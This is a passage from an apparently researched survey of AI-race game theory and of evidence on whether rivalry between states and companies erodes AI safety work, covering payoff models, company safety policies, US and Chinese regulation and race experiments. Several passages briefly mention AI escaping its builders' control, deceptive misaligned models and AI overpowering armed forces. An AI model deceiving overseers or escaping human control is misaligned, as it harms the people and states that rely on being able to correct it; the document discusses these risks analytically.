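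A country that accelerates while its rival does not raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, so it expects to gain (0.5 − *x*)*G*. Mutual restraint is stable if *c* is larger than this gain, but if *c* is smaller, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. When *G* is 10 and *x* is 0.2, *c* has to exceed 3 for restraint to be stable. If accelerating barely improves the odds, with *x* at 0.4, *c* has to exceed only 1. The shared cost therefore has to outweigh only the expected gain from accelerating, not the whole advantage of being first.

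Abraham and colleagues also model the race over many rounds, with both countries earning something from ordinary progress until AGI arrives. With *G* = 10, *x* = 0.2 and *c* = 1, a single round is a prisoner's dilemma. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable as long as a careful country earns 0.22 more per round than it would by accelerating alone. At a 50 percent chance, it has to earn 2 more. Restraint therefore gets harder as AGI gets closer, when the danger is also greatest.

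In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume, as people who want to race do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put survival first. They do not defend these assumptions. They argue that an AI able to overpower a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control. Governments that put survival first should give this threat heavy weight, along with the risks of war and of tyranny at home. They therefore describe the situation as a "trust dilemma", their name for an assurance game, in which states race only if they believe others will.

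*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, shows that fear of defeat does not change which game the states are playing. If losing the race lowers a state's payoff by 10 in the worked example, instead of by nothing, the threshold for *D* is still 6.7, because a state whose rival waits cannot lose the race. But waiting while the rival races now has a worse outcome, so with *D* at 20, State A has to be 64 percent sure that State B will wait for waiting to be the better choice, up from 47 percent.

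The essay responds to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argues that nothing like nuclear deterrence can work with AGI because building it and using it are the same act. Ash thinks the chance of doom would have to be well above 50 percent to deter anyone. That figure is about right if doom is only as bad as winning is good. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent chance is enough in the essay's model, and the heads of some AI companies have given estimates at least that high.

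Some models produce a prisoner's dilemma by assuming that states don't aim to avoid the disaster. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, on the grounds that defeat is an immediate danger and misalignment a future one. A government that sought only to maximize security in this sense would race however high the risk of disaster. The model assumes this aim, so it does not show that a government that cared about the disaster would also race.

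### The suicide region

David Tan, a finance researcher, argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a larger disaster does nothing to slow a race that has already begun. His model is a preemption game, a contest over timing in which each player gains by moving before the other. (The term does not imply a military attack.) Two states are developing an AI worth *V*, and the longer they work on safety, the higher the probability π that it is aligned. The first to deploy, the leader, pays a cost *I*. The follower gets a share *S* of the value, which Tan expects to be close to zero. Their expected payoffs are:

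Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from ruin, (1 − π)*D*, is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it cancels when the state compares the two. The state prefers to lead as soon as *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π). If it considered only whether deployment was worth the risk, it would wait until *V* exceeded (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/((1 − *S*)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, where a state deploys although it expects to be worse off than if nobody had.

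For example, let π = 0.7, *S* = 0, *I* = 1 and *D* = 30. Each state wants to lead once the AI is worth 1.4, but deploying it isn't worth the risk until its value reaches 14.3. At a value of 10, the leader expects −3 and the follower −9, so both rush. If *D* doubles to 60, the upper limit rises to 27.1 while the lower limit stays at 1.4, so a worse disaster enlarges the suicide region without delaying either state.

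Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that holds back can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. In the AI race, holding back gives no such protection. A plainer version of the argument, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, also includes the claim that states view certain defeat as worse than a high risk of catastrophe. The model does not depend on that claim, because its states expect the same chance of ruin whether they lead or follow. They would therefore rush even if they thought ruin far worse than defeat.

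Tan's model leaves out the possibility that both states wait, since the follower's payoff assumes that the other state has deployed. Tan acknowledges this, saying that Abraham and colleagues describe the period before a race begins, while he describes a race in which the rival accelerates by default. The two results are therefore compatible. In the RAND model, too, the shared loss cancels out if the rival accelerates, and the best response is to accelerate.

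The difference affects how a smaller AI disaster, a "Chernobyl moment", might change the race. Tan expects such a disaster to have little effect, because it would only raise governments' estimates of *D*. But in the worked example, an accident that raised both states' estimates of *D* from 5 to 10 would turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. A mutual halt would then be stable if the two states could arrange one, though the accident would not stop the race by itself.

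### Liability and a shared prize

Tan suggests making the leader pay for taking the risk. A state would put money in escrow before deploying its AI and lose it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. The penalty can't depend on a disaster happening, because there might be nobody left to collect it. Because only the leader would pay, this cost would not cancel out. Tan calculates that the liability would have to be 2*D* to make a state as cautious as a planner who counted both countries' losses.

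Tan concedes that no one could post a deposit worth twice the losses from global ruin, but thinks smaller deposits would still help. In the worked example, a side that would forfeit a deposit of just over 3.5 by deploying would do better to wait, whatever its rival did. The greater difficulty is finding someone able to confiscate a deposit from a nuclear-armed state.

The states could also agree in advance that the winner will share the prize. With the numbers used above, the suicide region disappears when the follower gets 47 percent, and the required share never goes above half. In the worked example, a 30 percent share would be enough to change the game, because deploying alone would then bring 4.9 − 0.3*D*, which is less than the 5 from mutual waiting even if *D* were zero. But the promise is least believable in the races where it is most needed, because a winner strong enough to dominate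 its rival could refuse to share.

### Where the cancellation fails

The risk of ruin cancels out of State A's choice only if that choice doesn't affect the chance of ruin. Suppose that State B is more careful, so that its AI would bring ruin with probability 0.2, compared with 0.4 for State A's, and that only the winner's AI matters. If State B is going to deploy, State A's expected payoff is −0.2*D* if it waits and 3 − 0.3*D* if it joins in with an even chance of winning. When *D* is above 30, State A does better by letting State B win. But few governments would admit that their rival was more careful.

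The cancellation also fails if each deployment is a separate danger. If the two AIs each have an independent 0.3 chance of causing ruin, a second deployment raises the total from 0.3 to 0.51. Even if its rival is certain to deploy, State A does better by waiting once *D* is above about 11.7, because it expects 2.45 − 0.51*D* from joining in and −0.3*D* from waiting. In a comment under *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the essay's author similarly argues that mutual restraint can become the only equilibrium if a loser's misaligned AI can also cause doom. Whether the cancellation holds therefore depends heavily on whether all advanced AIs would share one flaw, and Polborn's and Gan's models differ on this.

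Most importantly, the rival might wait. Tan assumes that it will deploy, but this has to be checked for each government, and the evidence that Beijing has committed itself to a race for human-level AI is weak. A Chinese official has better grounds for assuming that the United States will deploy, because American leaders say that they are racing.

If each state can watch the other and has time to respond, neither has to rely on trust. Suppose State A moves first, in full view, and *D* is 20. If State A waits, State B's best response is to wait, and both get 5. If State A deploys, State B deploys too, and each expects −2.5. State A therefore waits. This doesn't work when *D* is below the threshold of 6.7, because State B would then deploy even if State A waited.

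Monitoring can also be dangerous, according to Tan. A leader that sees its rival is years from deployment can take the time to be careful, but a state that is behind may rush out an unsafe system if it sees that its rival is about to deploy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, thinks any arms-control agreement would be unstable because breaking out of it would be too easy. But even when breaking out is easy, a state may have reason not to do it. With *D* at 20, a state that broke out alone would expect 1 instead of 5, so it would do so only if it thought the danger was smaller than that or feared that the other side was about to cheat.

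### A moratorium out of self-interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when self-interest would lead each state to halt work on superintelligence. In their model, a state either pauses, which makes its AI completely safe, or races, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins. They take the 15 percent from surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely. They express the harm from a catastrophe, *C*, as a multiple of the value of winning safely. The table applies their formulas to a winner-takes-all race in which luck plays a small part. In the second row, one state is far enough ahead to win 88 percent of the time if both choose the same policy.

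| | Both race | In between | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| **States level** | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9: both racing and both pausing are stable | *C* above 8.9 |
| **One state well ahead** | *C* below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6: the leader pauses and the laggard races | *C* above 3.6 |

A leader may pause while its rival races, because the leader is likely to win anyway and has little to gain from taking risks, while the laggard can only hope to win by skipping precautions. This does not arise in the symmetric worked example. More uncertainty about the technology makes a pause easier to sustain. If the model's measure of uncertainty doubles, the limits for evenly matched states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2.

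The last column of the table seems to contradict Tan, because there a state pauses even if its rival races. It pauses because it can still win. When the two states are level, a pausing state has an 18 percent chance of beating a racing rival, and its AI would then be safe, so pausing lowers the overall risk. That chance makes sense for a state that keeps working slowly and carefully, but not for one that has actually stopped. If a pausing state could not win, the harm from a disaster would cancel out again, and mutual racing would remain stable however bad the disaster.

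Roussel and colleagues think that there is little room for a moratorium now, but that the room is growing because people increasingly see the danger. They cite experts' open letters, American polls and the safety institutes that several governments set up from 2023. Most of this evidence concerns researchers and the public, but the model depends on what the leaders of two governments believe. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely.

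*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation brings the highest economic growth but each side does better by sabotaging the other. It then adds "wonder weapons" that might come with AGI, repeated play and the option of a preemptive strike, and each addition makes the competition less stable. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, however, repeated play can sustain cooperation, so repeated play alone does not make a long race safer.

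Root finds a possible basis for cooperation only after adding dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology. This build-up can be hard to notice from year to year. For example, a 3 percent chance of ruin each year adds up to about 26 percent over ten years. A government that looks only at the coming year could reasonably decide to race, and keep deciding to, until the total risk was far higher than it would have accepted at the start.

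### If the two states disagree about the risk

Abraham et al. and Roussel et al. assume that both states see the same danger, and leave disagreement about it to future work. Such disagreement has a large effect in the worked example. A state that puts the probability of ruin at *p* and expects its rival to wait will wait too only if *D* is above 5/*p* − 10.

| The state's estimate of the probability of ruin | How large *D* must be for the state to wait |
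|---|---|
| 50 percent | Any size |
| 30 percent | 6.7 |
| 10 percent | 40 |
| 5 percent | 90 |
| 1 percent | 490 |

Suppose both states agree that *D* is 20, but State A puts the probability of ruin at 30 percent and State B at 10 percent. State B expects 7 from deploying alone, which is better than 5, so it deploys regardless of what State A does. If State A knows this, it deploys too. One optimistic government is enough to start the race, even if the other would have waited. State A would also deploy if it wrongly believed that State B was optimistic.

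Both states would still prefer that both waited. State B expects only 2.5, by its own estimate, if both deploy, so it would have reason to sign an agreement to wait. But it would also be tempted to break the agreement, because doing so would gain it 2. State A has no such temptation and stands to gain 7.5 if both wait. It could pay State B a little more than 2 to keep the agreement and still be much better off, provided it could verify that State B was waiting.

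Another kind of disagreement is harder to settle, because each state may think it is the careful one. Suppose each believes that its own AI has a 20 percent chance of causing ruin and its rival's a 40 percent chance. Against a rival that deploys, each now gains 4 + 0.1*D* by deploying as well. The disaster no longer cancels out, and it adds to the incentive to race, because the worse it would be, the more urgent it seems to keep AI out of the rival's hands. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". Under these beliefs, a frightening accident would speed up the race, because each government would see it as proof that the other must not win.

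A government may also not believe in superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes some actors who see a contest that nobody can risk losing and others who see an ordinary technology race that needs no special coordination. A government in the second group sees no reason to wait, so it may go ahead with a dangerous system for the sake of economic growth. A rival watching its data centres may conclude that the government is making a bid for dominance.

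More evidence about the risk would help bring the estimates closer together, but each government has a motive to exaggerate the danger when it wants the other to slow down. Some officials in Beijing already suspect that American warnings are meant to slow China down. A warning is more convincing when the government giving it also slows its own work, but a government that is sure its rival will deploy has no reason to slow down.

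## What has been observed: rivalry and safety work in practice

The models of AI races mostly predict less safety work when a rival is close. Some developers and governments have behaved that way since 2025 and others have not. In most cases it is hard to tell whether a rival state or a rival company was responsible.

### What would count as evidence

Researchers could isolate the effect of rivalry between states by studying a developer whose commercial competitors stayed the same while its view of a foreign rival changed. If the developer then cut its safety tests, the foreign rival would be the likely cause. Military projects are also informative, because armies don't compete for customers. A speech that mentions China is weak evidence. A written decision to accept more risk because of China would be stronger evidence, especially if engineers then dropped a precaution.

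Geopolitical and commercial rivalry are seldom separate in real events. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower price. Sam Altman of OpenAI welcomed the new competitor and wrote, "we will pull up some releases". So a Chinese model made an American company hurry. But DeepSeek was competing for the same users as Google and Anthropic, and a French company with an equally cheap model might have had the same effect.

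In April of that year, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave some safety testers from months to days. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. The report is unusually direct evidence because it concerns safety testing itself, but the competitors it named, Meta, Google and xAI, were all American.

Companies also have a motive to cite China as a reason to oppose regulation. In 2023 Altman told the Senate that the government should license the most powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead. China was a rival both times, but by 2025 OpenAI had a much larger business to protect and the US president disliked regulation, so Altman's change of mind is weak evidence of China's effect.

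Companies publish their policies and some test results but rarely disclose how many people or how much computing they devote to safety. Most of the available evidence is therefore about promises and rules.

### OpenAI's clause about competitors

In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself permission to relax its safeguards if a competitor was careless. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on models that could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. If another developer builds or releases a system at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first rigorously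 confirm that this has happened, and it must also:

- judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- acknowledge the change publicly
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

The last condition prevents a downward spiral. If two companies had the same clause and one lowered its safeguards to just above the other's, the second company could not use the clause to go lower. But OpenAI could end up only slightly safer than the least careful developer in the world. This is close to Polborn's model, in which everyone matches the most reckless player.

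The clause makes more sense for misuse than for loss of control. If a criminal can already get help with a computer virus from a rival's model, OpenAI protects few people by refusing. But a rival's carelessness does not make a misaligned OpenAI model any safer, and the clause also covers AI that improves itself, which OpenAI links to loss of control. The condition about overall risk should rule out any relaxation there, but OpenAI would decide whether that condition is met. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework objected to the clause, among other things.

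OpenAI would have to announce any use of the clause, and no such announcement has come to light. But rivals' releases also enter its decisions outside the clause. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it takes account of "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning what other companies have already released. This doesn't count as an adjustment, so the three conditions don't apply. The clause also doesn't distinguish between countries, so a model from either Hangzhou or California could trigger it.

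A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, has no such clause. It sets out how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. Under it, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, whatever its competitors do. This commitment has some legal force, because California can fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, and it describes most of its risk levels for loss of control as exploratory. The *Preparedness Framework* also stays in force.

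OpenAI's conduct in 2026 suggests that an accident can influence a company more than competition does, at least for a time. The company began rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* after the break-in at Hugging Face, when a new model called Astra was approaching the Critical level in cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that new monitoring added about 20 percent in computing overhead. That is a lot for a company short of chips. In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had become its first model to reach the Critical level and would have stronger safeguards for release. The 2025 policy required OpenAI to halt development at that level only until it had specified adequate safeguards, which is much easier to do in a race than halting until the danger has passed.

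### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first safety policy, published in 2023, allowed for looser restrictions in an extreme emergency, if "a clearly bad actor (such as a rogue state)" was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Otherwise, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains.

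In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Semafor reported that one executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down by itself without regulation. According to Time, Anthropic instead promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. It would delay development only if its leaders thought both that it was ahead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors".

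This is the best documented case of competition weakening a safety promise, because Anthropic gave competition as a reason. It is poor evidence about the effect of competition with China, because Anthropic's closest competitors were OpenAI and Google. The best Chinese models were some months behind, so the pledge would probably have come under the same pressure if China had built no AI. A weaker promise also does not prove that anyone did less safety work. In November, Anthropic delayed training its next model, though no pledge required it to.

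Anthropic's new policy matches one prediction of the race models. In the 2013 model with public information, a developer can be careful in proportion to its lead. The policy includes a version of that rule, but a company in a close race may never be sure it is ahead.

### Washington loosens its rules, then withdraws two models

For most of 2025, American policy followed the pattern the race argument predicts. On his first day back in office, President Trump cancelled an order by President Biden that had required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Three days later he signed a replacement titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". In December he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws on AI, arguing that the country was in a race with its adversaries and that its companies had to be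 free of cumbersome regulation.

The argument about competition with China did not persuade everyone. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a plan to stop states from regulating AI, though the plan's supporters had warned that a patchwork of state laws would help China. California passed its law on frontier models two months later. The Trump administration opposes regulation in many other industries, so it might have cancelled Biden's executive order on AI even if China had been far behind. Competition with China gave the administration a respectable reason to cancel the order, but that doesn't show that competition caused the decision.

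The armed forces provide clearer evidence. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 treats military AI as a race that speed will decide. It instructs the department to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", and it calls for the newest commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of their public release. "Imperfect alignment" could mean disagreement among officials rather than AIs with the wrong goals. Still, no other public document comes as close to showing a state deciding to accept more risk from AI because of its rivals. It is not publicly known whether anyone has dropped a test as a result, and most military uses of AI are still far from the kind that could escape human control.

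In June 2026 the same government moved to restrict American AI models, which the simple version of the race argument would not predict. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the events. An executive order that month called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI at first limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6. Lawfare argues that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

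The US government took two of the country's best models off the market, which it would have been unlikely to do if it cared only about staying ahead. The episode shows that it can stop a leading company within days and that it will accept a short delay.

It is weaker evidence that the government will slow down for safety. Export controls exist to keep technology away from foreigners, and a fear that rivals would exploit the models comes from competition rather than restraining it. Rivalry may therefore make a government stricter about who can use a model but not about how the company trains it. Withdrawing a model from the market also need not interrupt research inside the company, where a loss of control could begin.

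Outsiders cannot check which concern is behind the new tests. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). If the tests measure only whether models help with weapons and cyberattacks, they will do little about the deceptive models that Cotra describes.

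### What Chinese law requires

China has had compulsory checks for longer. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow interim measures issued by seven government agencies. The AI's output must uphold "core socialist values". If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. An official standard for these assessments lists 31 risks, starting with political ones such as incitement to overthrow the state, followed by discrimination, commercial offences and privacy violations. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated text, images and sound.

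These duties take time and money, and the Chinese government has kept them throughout its competition with the United States. That counts against the idea that a state in a race will always give up regulation for speed. However, the rules mainly protect political stability, which the Communist Party values for its own sake, and a model could handle every question about Tiananmen Square as required and still be misaligned.

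The measures also exempt systems that a company does not offer to the public, so a Chinese laboratory could train a very capable model and use it for its own research without registering it. Official guidance from September 2025 discusses loss of control, but companies are free to ignore it. On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). Such standards could close the gap if they apply to training and internal use.

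There is a little evidence that the wish to catch up also softened China's rules. The first draft, from April 2023, would have required companies to guarantee that their training data were true and accurate. The final version requires them to take effective measures to improve the data. By then ChatGPT was eight months old and Chinese companies had nothing as good. But the economy was also weak, and the companies had complained that no one could meet the draft's standard. Any of these could explain the change.

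### Moonshot gives up some hacking ability

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to limit misuse, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The company's previous model had scored 33 percent.

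Moonshot published the model's weights in November. After publishing weights, a company can no longer monitor how people use the model or withdraw it, so leaving out dangerous knowledge is one of the few precautions it can take. Leaving it out would also be an odd choice if Moonshot were building weapons for the state, although the company could keep a more dangerous version for private customers.

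Moonshot sacrificed little. The model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor, and on 3 December it led the open-weight models on an index kept by Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The case shows that a company in second place will accept a precaution that does little harm to its market position, but not whether Moonshot would accept a delay of several months. The precaution also does not address misalignment, which does not depend on what a model's training data contains about computer viruses.

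### Intelligence Rising

Real cases are few and ambiguous, so researchers have also observed people playing the rivals in a simulation. Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which teams represent the American and Chinese governments and technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn, every team chooses two policy actions without knowing what the others will do, and divides its research effort among projects, including safety. Teams may keep their choices secret. When a team deploys an AI powerful enough to transform society, a dice roll determines whether it is safe.

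*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. No team delayed deployment because of an imminent safety concern, although the person running the game explicitly offered that choice in almost every case. Many of the players knew a lot about AI risk, and in at least ten games more than half of them worked in AI development or governance.

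Teams playing companies spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was. As the end of the game approached, they either neglected it until the last moment or tried to get a government to pay for it. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or to develop the AI jointly, at least one team usually cheated. Some players paused before the most advanced AI was within reach, and this often prevented a disaster. Caution seems to have been easier when that AI was still some way off, which is consistent with Abraham and colleagues' finding that restraint gets harder as AGI gets closer.

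The games also hint at how rivalry between companies differs from rivalry between states. Players portrayed both governments as more responsible than the companies, and the Chinese government as at least as careful as the American one. Safety often suffered even when the governments were barely involved, because the companies were racing one another. Rivalry between the states appeared more in theft, broken agreements and attacks by the losing side. If real life resembled the games, commercial competition would be the main threat to safety work, and competition between states would be the main obstacle to an agreement to restore it.

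There are several reasons to doubt these findings. They are the recollections of three people who helped design the games and ran them, and written notes exist for only 17 of the 43 games. The designers made companies outpace governments that did not act early, so some of what they observed was built into the design. In the games with agreements, the person in charge could privately ask each team whether it wanted to cheat, which may have prompted some players to consider it. Most games took place in Britain, the United States or other Western countries, so the Chinese government's careful behaviour in them largely reflects Western ideas of how it would act.

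The game's format weakens the finding about delay. On the last turn, a team gained nothing by waiting because the game was about to end, and a team that gambled and lost had lost only a game. Real leaders could wait for the next year, and they would be risking their country if they gambled. However, none of the players chose to wait, even though doing so could have earned them the admiration of a room full of people worried about AI.

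### A race game played for money

A controlled experiment can avoid some of these problems. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of strangers played an online game as companies in a race, and the analysis covers 338 of them. In each round, each player chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also paid 1.4 points more per round, whatever the other player did. After the fifth round, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them.

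Only winners and players who tied risked a setback, which would wipe out all their earnings from the race. Its probability was the share of rounds in which the player had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 60 percent for some pairs and 90 percent for others. The researchers expected pairs with the higher maximum to play more safely.

The two groups barely differed. People's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either. This seems to weaken the hope that a larger danger will deter a race, but the rules of the game offer a simple explanation. In a game of nine rounds with the 90 percent maximum, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. If one of them plays Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize with a 10 percent risk of a setback, and earns about 99 points on average. If both always play Unsafe, each earns about 7 on average.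 The first small risk is therefore very tempting even when the full risk is ruinous, and each player has reason to fear that the other will take it. The researchers later added a group with a maximum of 10 percent, but their paper gives conflicting accounts of whether that group took more risks or fewer.

The opponent's last move did predict a player's choice. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just done so. This is the experiment's most robust result. It fits the idea that rivals copy each other's carelessness, and suggests that they might also copy each other's care.

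The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is much weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, the odds of an Unsafe choice fell by about a quarter for each step a player was ahead. This result is barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a round in which a player had chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is the opposite, and players who were further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, so another experiment should confirm the results before anyone uses them to predict what Beijing or Washington would do if it were behind.

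Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven AI models play the same game in races with two to five players. Models that chose Unsafe about equally often could respond quite differently to an opponent's moves or to being behind. Adding competitors had no consistent effect. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the score, and rewording the game could change what they did. Simulations of this kind are not yet a substitute for studying people, let alone governments.

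The experiment with people has a more basic limit as evidence about rivalry, because everyone in it had a rival. The researchers varied the danger but not the competition, so they cannot say whether people would have been more careful alone. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a misaligned AI could harm both countries. A better test would include a disaster that ruined everyone. It would give some players no opponent, tell others that they faced a domestic company, and tell the rest that they faced a foreign state. If the last group took the most risks, that would be the first direct evidence that rivalry between states increases risk-taking beyond the effect of ordinary competition.

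## Whether the first state would gain lasting dominance, and what could follow

Governments fear that the first state to build human-level AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The country that comes second may then lose its independence permanently. If the first state would gain only a profitable head start, governments have much less reason to hurry.

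### What makes an advantage decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) for a level of advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". This is a much higher standard than a temporary lead, which rivals can close, and it is also higher than ordinary military superiority. The United States has had the world's strongest armed forces for decades, but it cannot dictate policy to China or Russia, because both could answer an attack with nuclear weapons. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry, points out that dominating the world may be much harder than being able to destroy it, since the state or group with the advantage may also have to be safe from any attack.

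Bostrom separates having a decisive strategic advantage from being willing to use it. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger pimpale argues that willingness should count, because a weapon that a state would never use gives it no power. On this view, a state has a decisive advantage if it could stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, and might plausibly choose to. Against a nuclear-armed rival, the state would have to destroy the rival's weapons, prevent the rival's leaders from ordering retaliation, or make retaliation bearable, for instance with missile defences.

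The argument that the first state to build human-level AI would gain this advantage has four premises:

1. AI that does AI research makes the leader's lead grow.
2. The leading state can turn its AI into economic and military power.
3. Rivals cannot copy or steal the AI in time.
4. The state controls the AI it has built.

The conclusion requires all four to be true, so if each had a 70 percent chance given the ones before it, the conclusion would have a 24 percent chance. A government could not plan on winning dominance with those odds, though its rival would still have to take the possibility seriously.

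### Does the lead grow?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive, because those months might separate roughly human-level AI from AI far beyond it. If AI made research ten times faster, a seven-month lead would amount to nearly six years of progress at the old pace. But the laggard would make the same progress seven months later. The gap in ability could therefore become enormous and then close again, so the leader would have to use its advantage quickly or hold the laggard back.

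The best objection is that AI research requires chips, electricity and time to run experiments, as well as researchers. Suppose a quarter of a research project's time goes on experiments that AI cannot speed up. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the project would finish only four times as fast. Better researchers might need fewer experiments, but nobody knows how many fewer.

Greater resources alone have not given the United States a growing lead in AI so far. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that the country had about ten times as much AI computing as China, and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024 against China's $9.3 billion, but did not gain a lasting lead in capability. One reason is that computing became much more productive, with the cost of running a model of a given quality falling 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. This evidence comes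 from a time when people did most of the research, so it is a weak guide to what will happen when AIs do most of it.

### Does capability become power?

CNAS lists five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance of power between the United States and China. This table shows them with simple examples.

| Mechanism | How it could help the first state | How it could disappoint or harm it |
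|---|---|---|
| Faster growth and more productive capacity | AIs design and manage cheaper factories | Energy, materials and permits run short |
| Influence over the world's information | Other countries rely on its AI for news and advice | Governments block foreign AI |
| New military capabilities | Better drones, cyberattacks and missile defence | Production takes years, and rivals find countermeasures |
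| Large-scale misalignment or loss of control | A rival's AI fails first | Its own AI fails |
| Downstream political effects | A richer state attracts allies | Job losses divide the country |

CNAS doubts that dominance would follow automatically, partly because AGI might not always do particular valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives.

History suggests that new technologies can change the balance of power profoundly but slowly. OpenAI's *International Security* argues that general-purpose technologies and economic growth have often changed it more than particular weapons have. For example, inventors developed the marine chronometer for commercial navigation, but it also allowed European navies to reach countries that had been safe from them. *Engines of Power*, by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, studies such military changes, including those that followed electricity. *Against racing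 to AGI* draws on their work to argue that AI is unlikely to bring quick military dominance, because military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons.

In "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead in superintelligence would be harder to offset than a lead in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles. He thinks superintelligence would supply billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could improve every weapon at once, so a country that fell behind could not easily make up for it elsewhere.

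Nuclear weapons are the hardest test of his claim. If an attack destroyed 98 percent of an arsenal of 600 warheads, the remaining 12 could destroy several large cities. Because the attacker could not rehearse against the real arsenal, its leaders would have to trust an AI's assurance that the first attempt would succeed, so the second premise depends on the fourth.

### Dominance through growth alone

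A state might not need to defeat anyone if its economy became large enough. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the fact that two economies growing at the same percentage rate keep the same relative size. After AGI, an economy could turn its output into more AI workers and robots, which would produce still more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. Forethought illustrates this with the equation:

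*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*)

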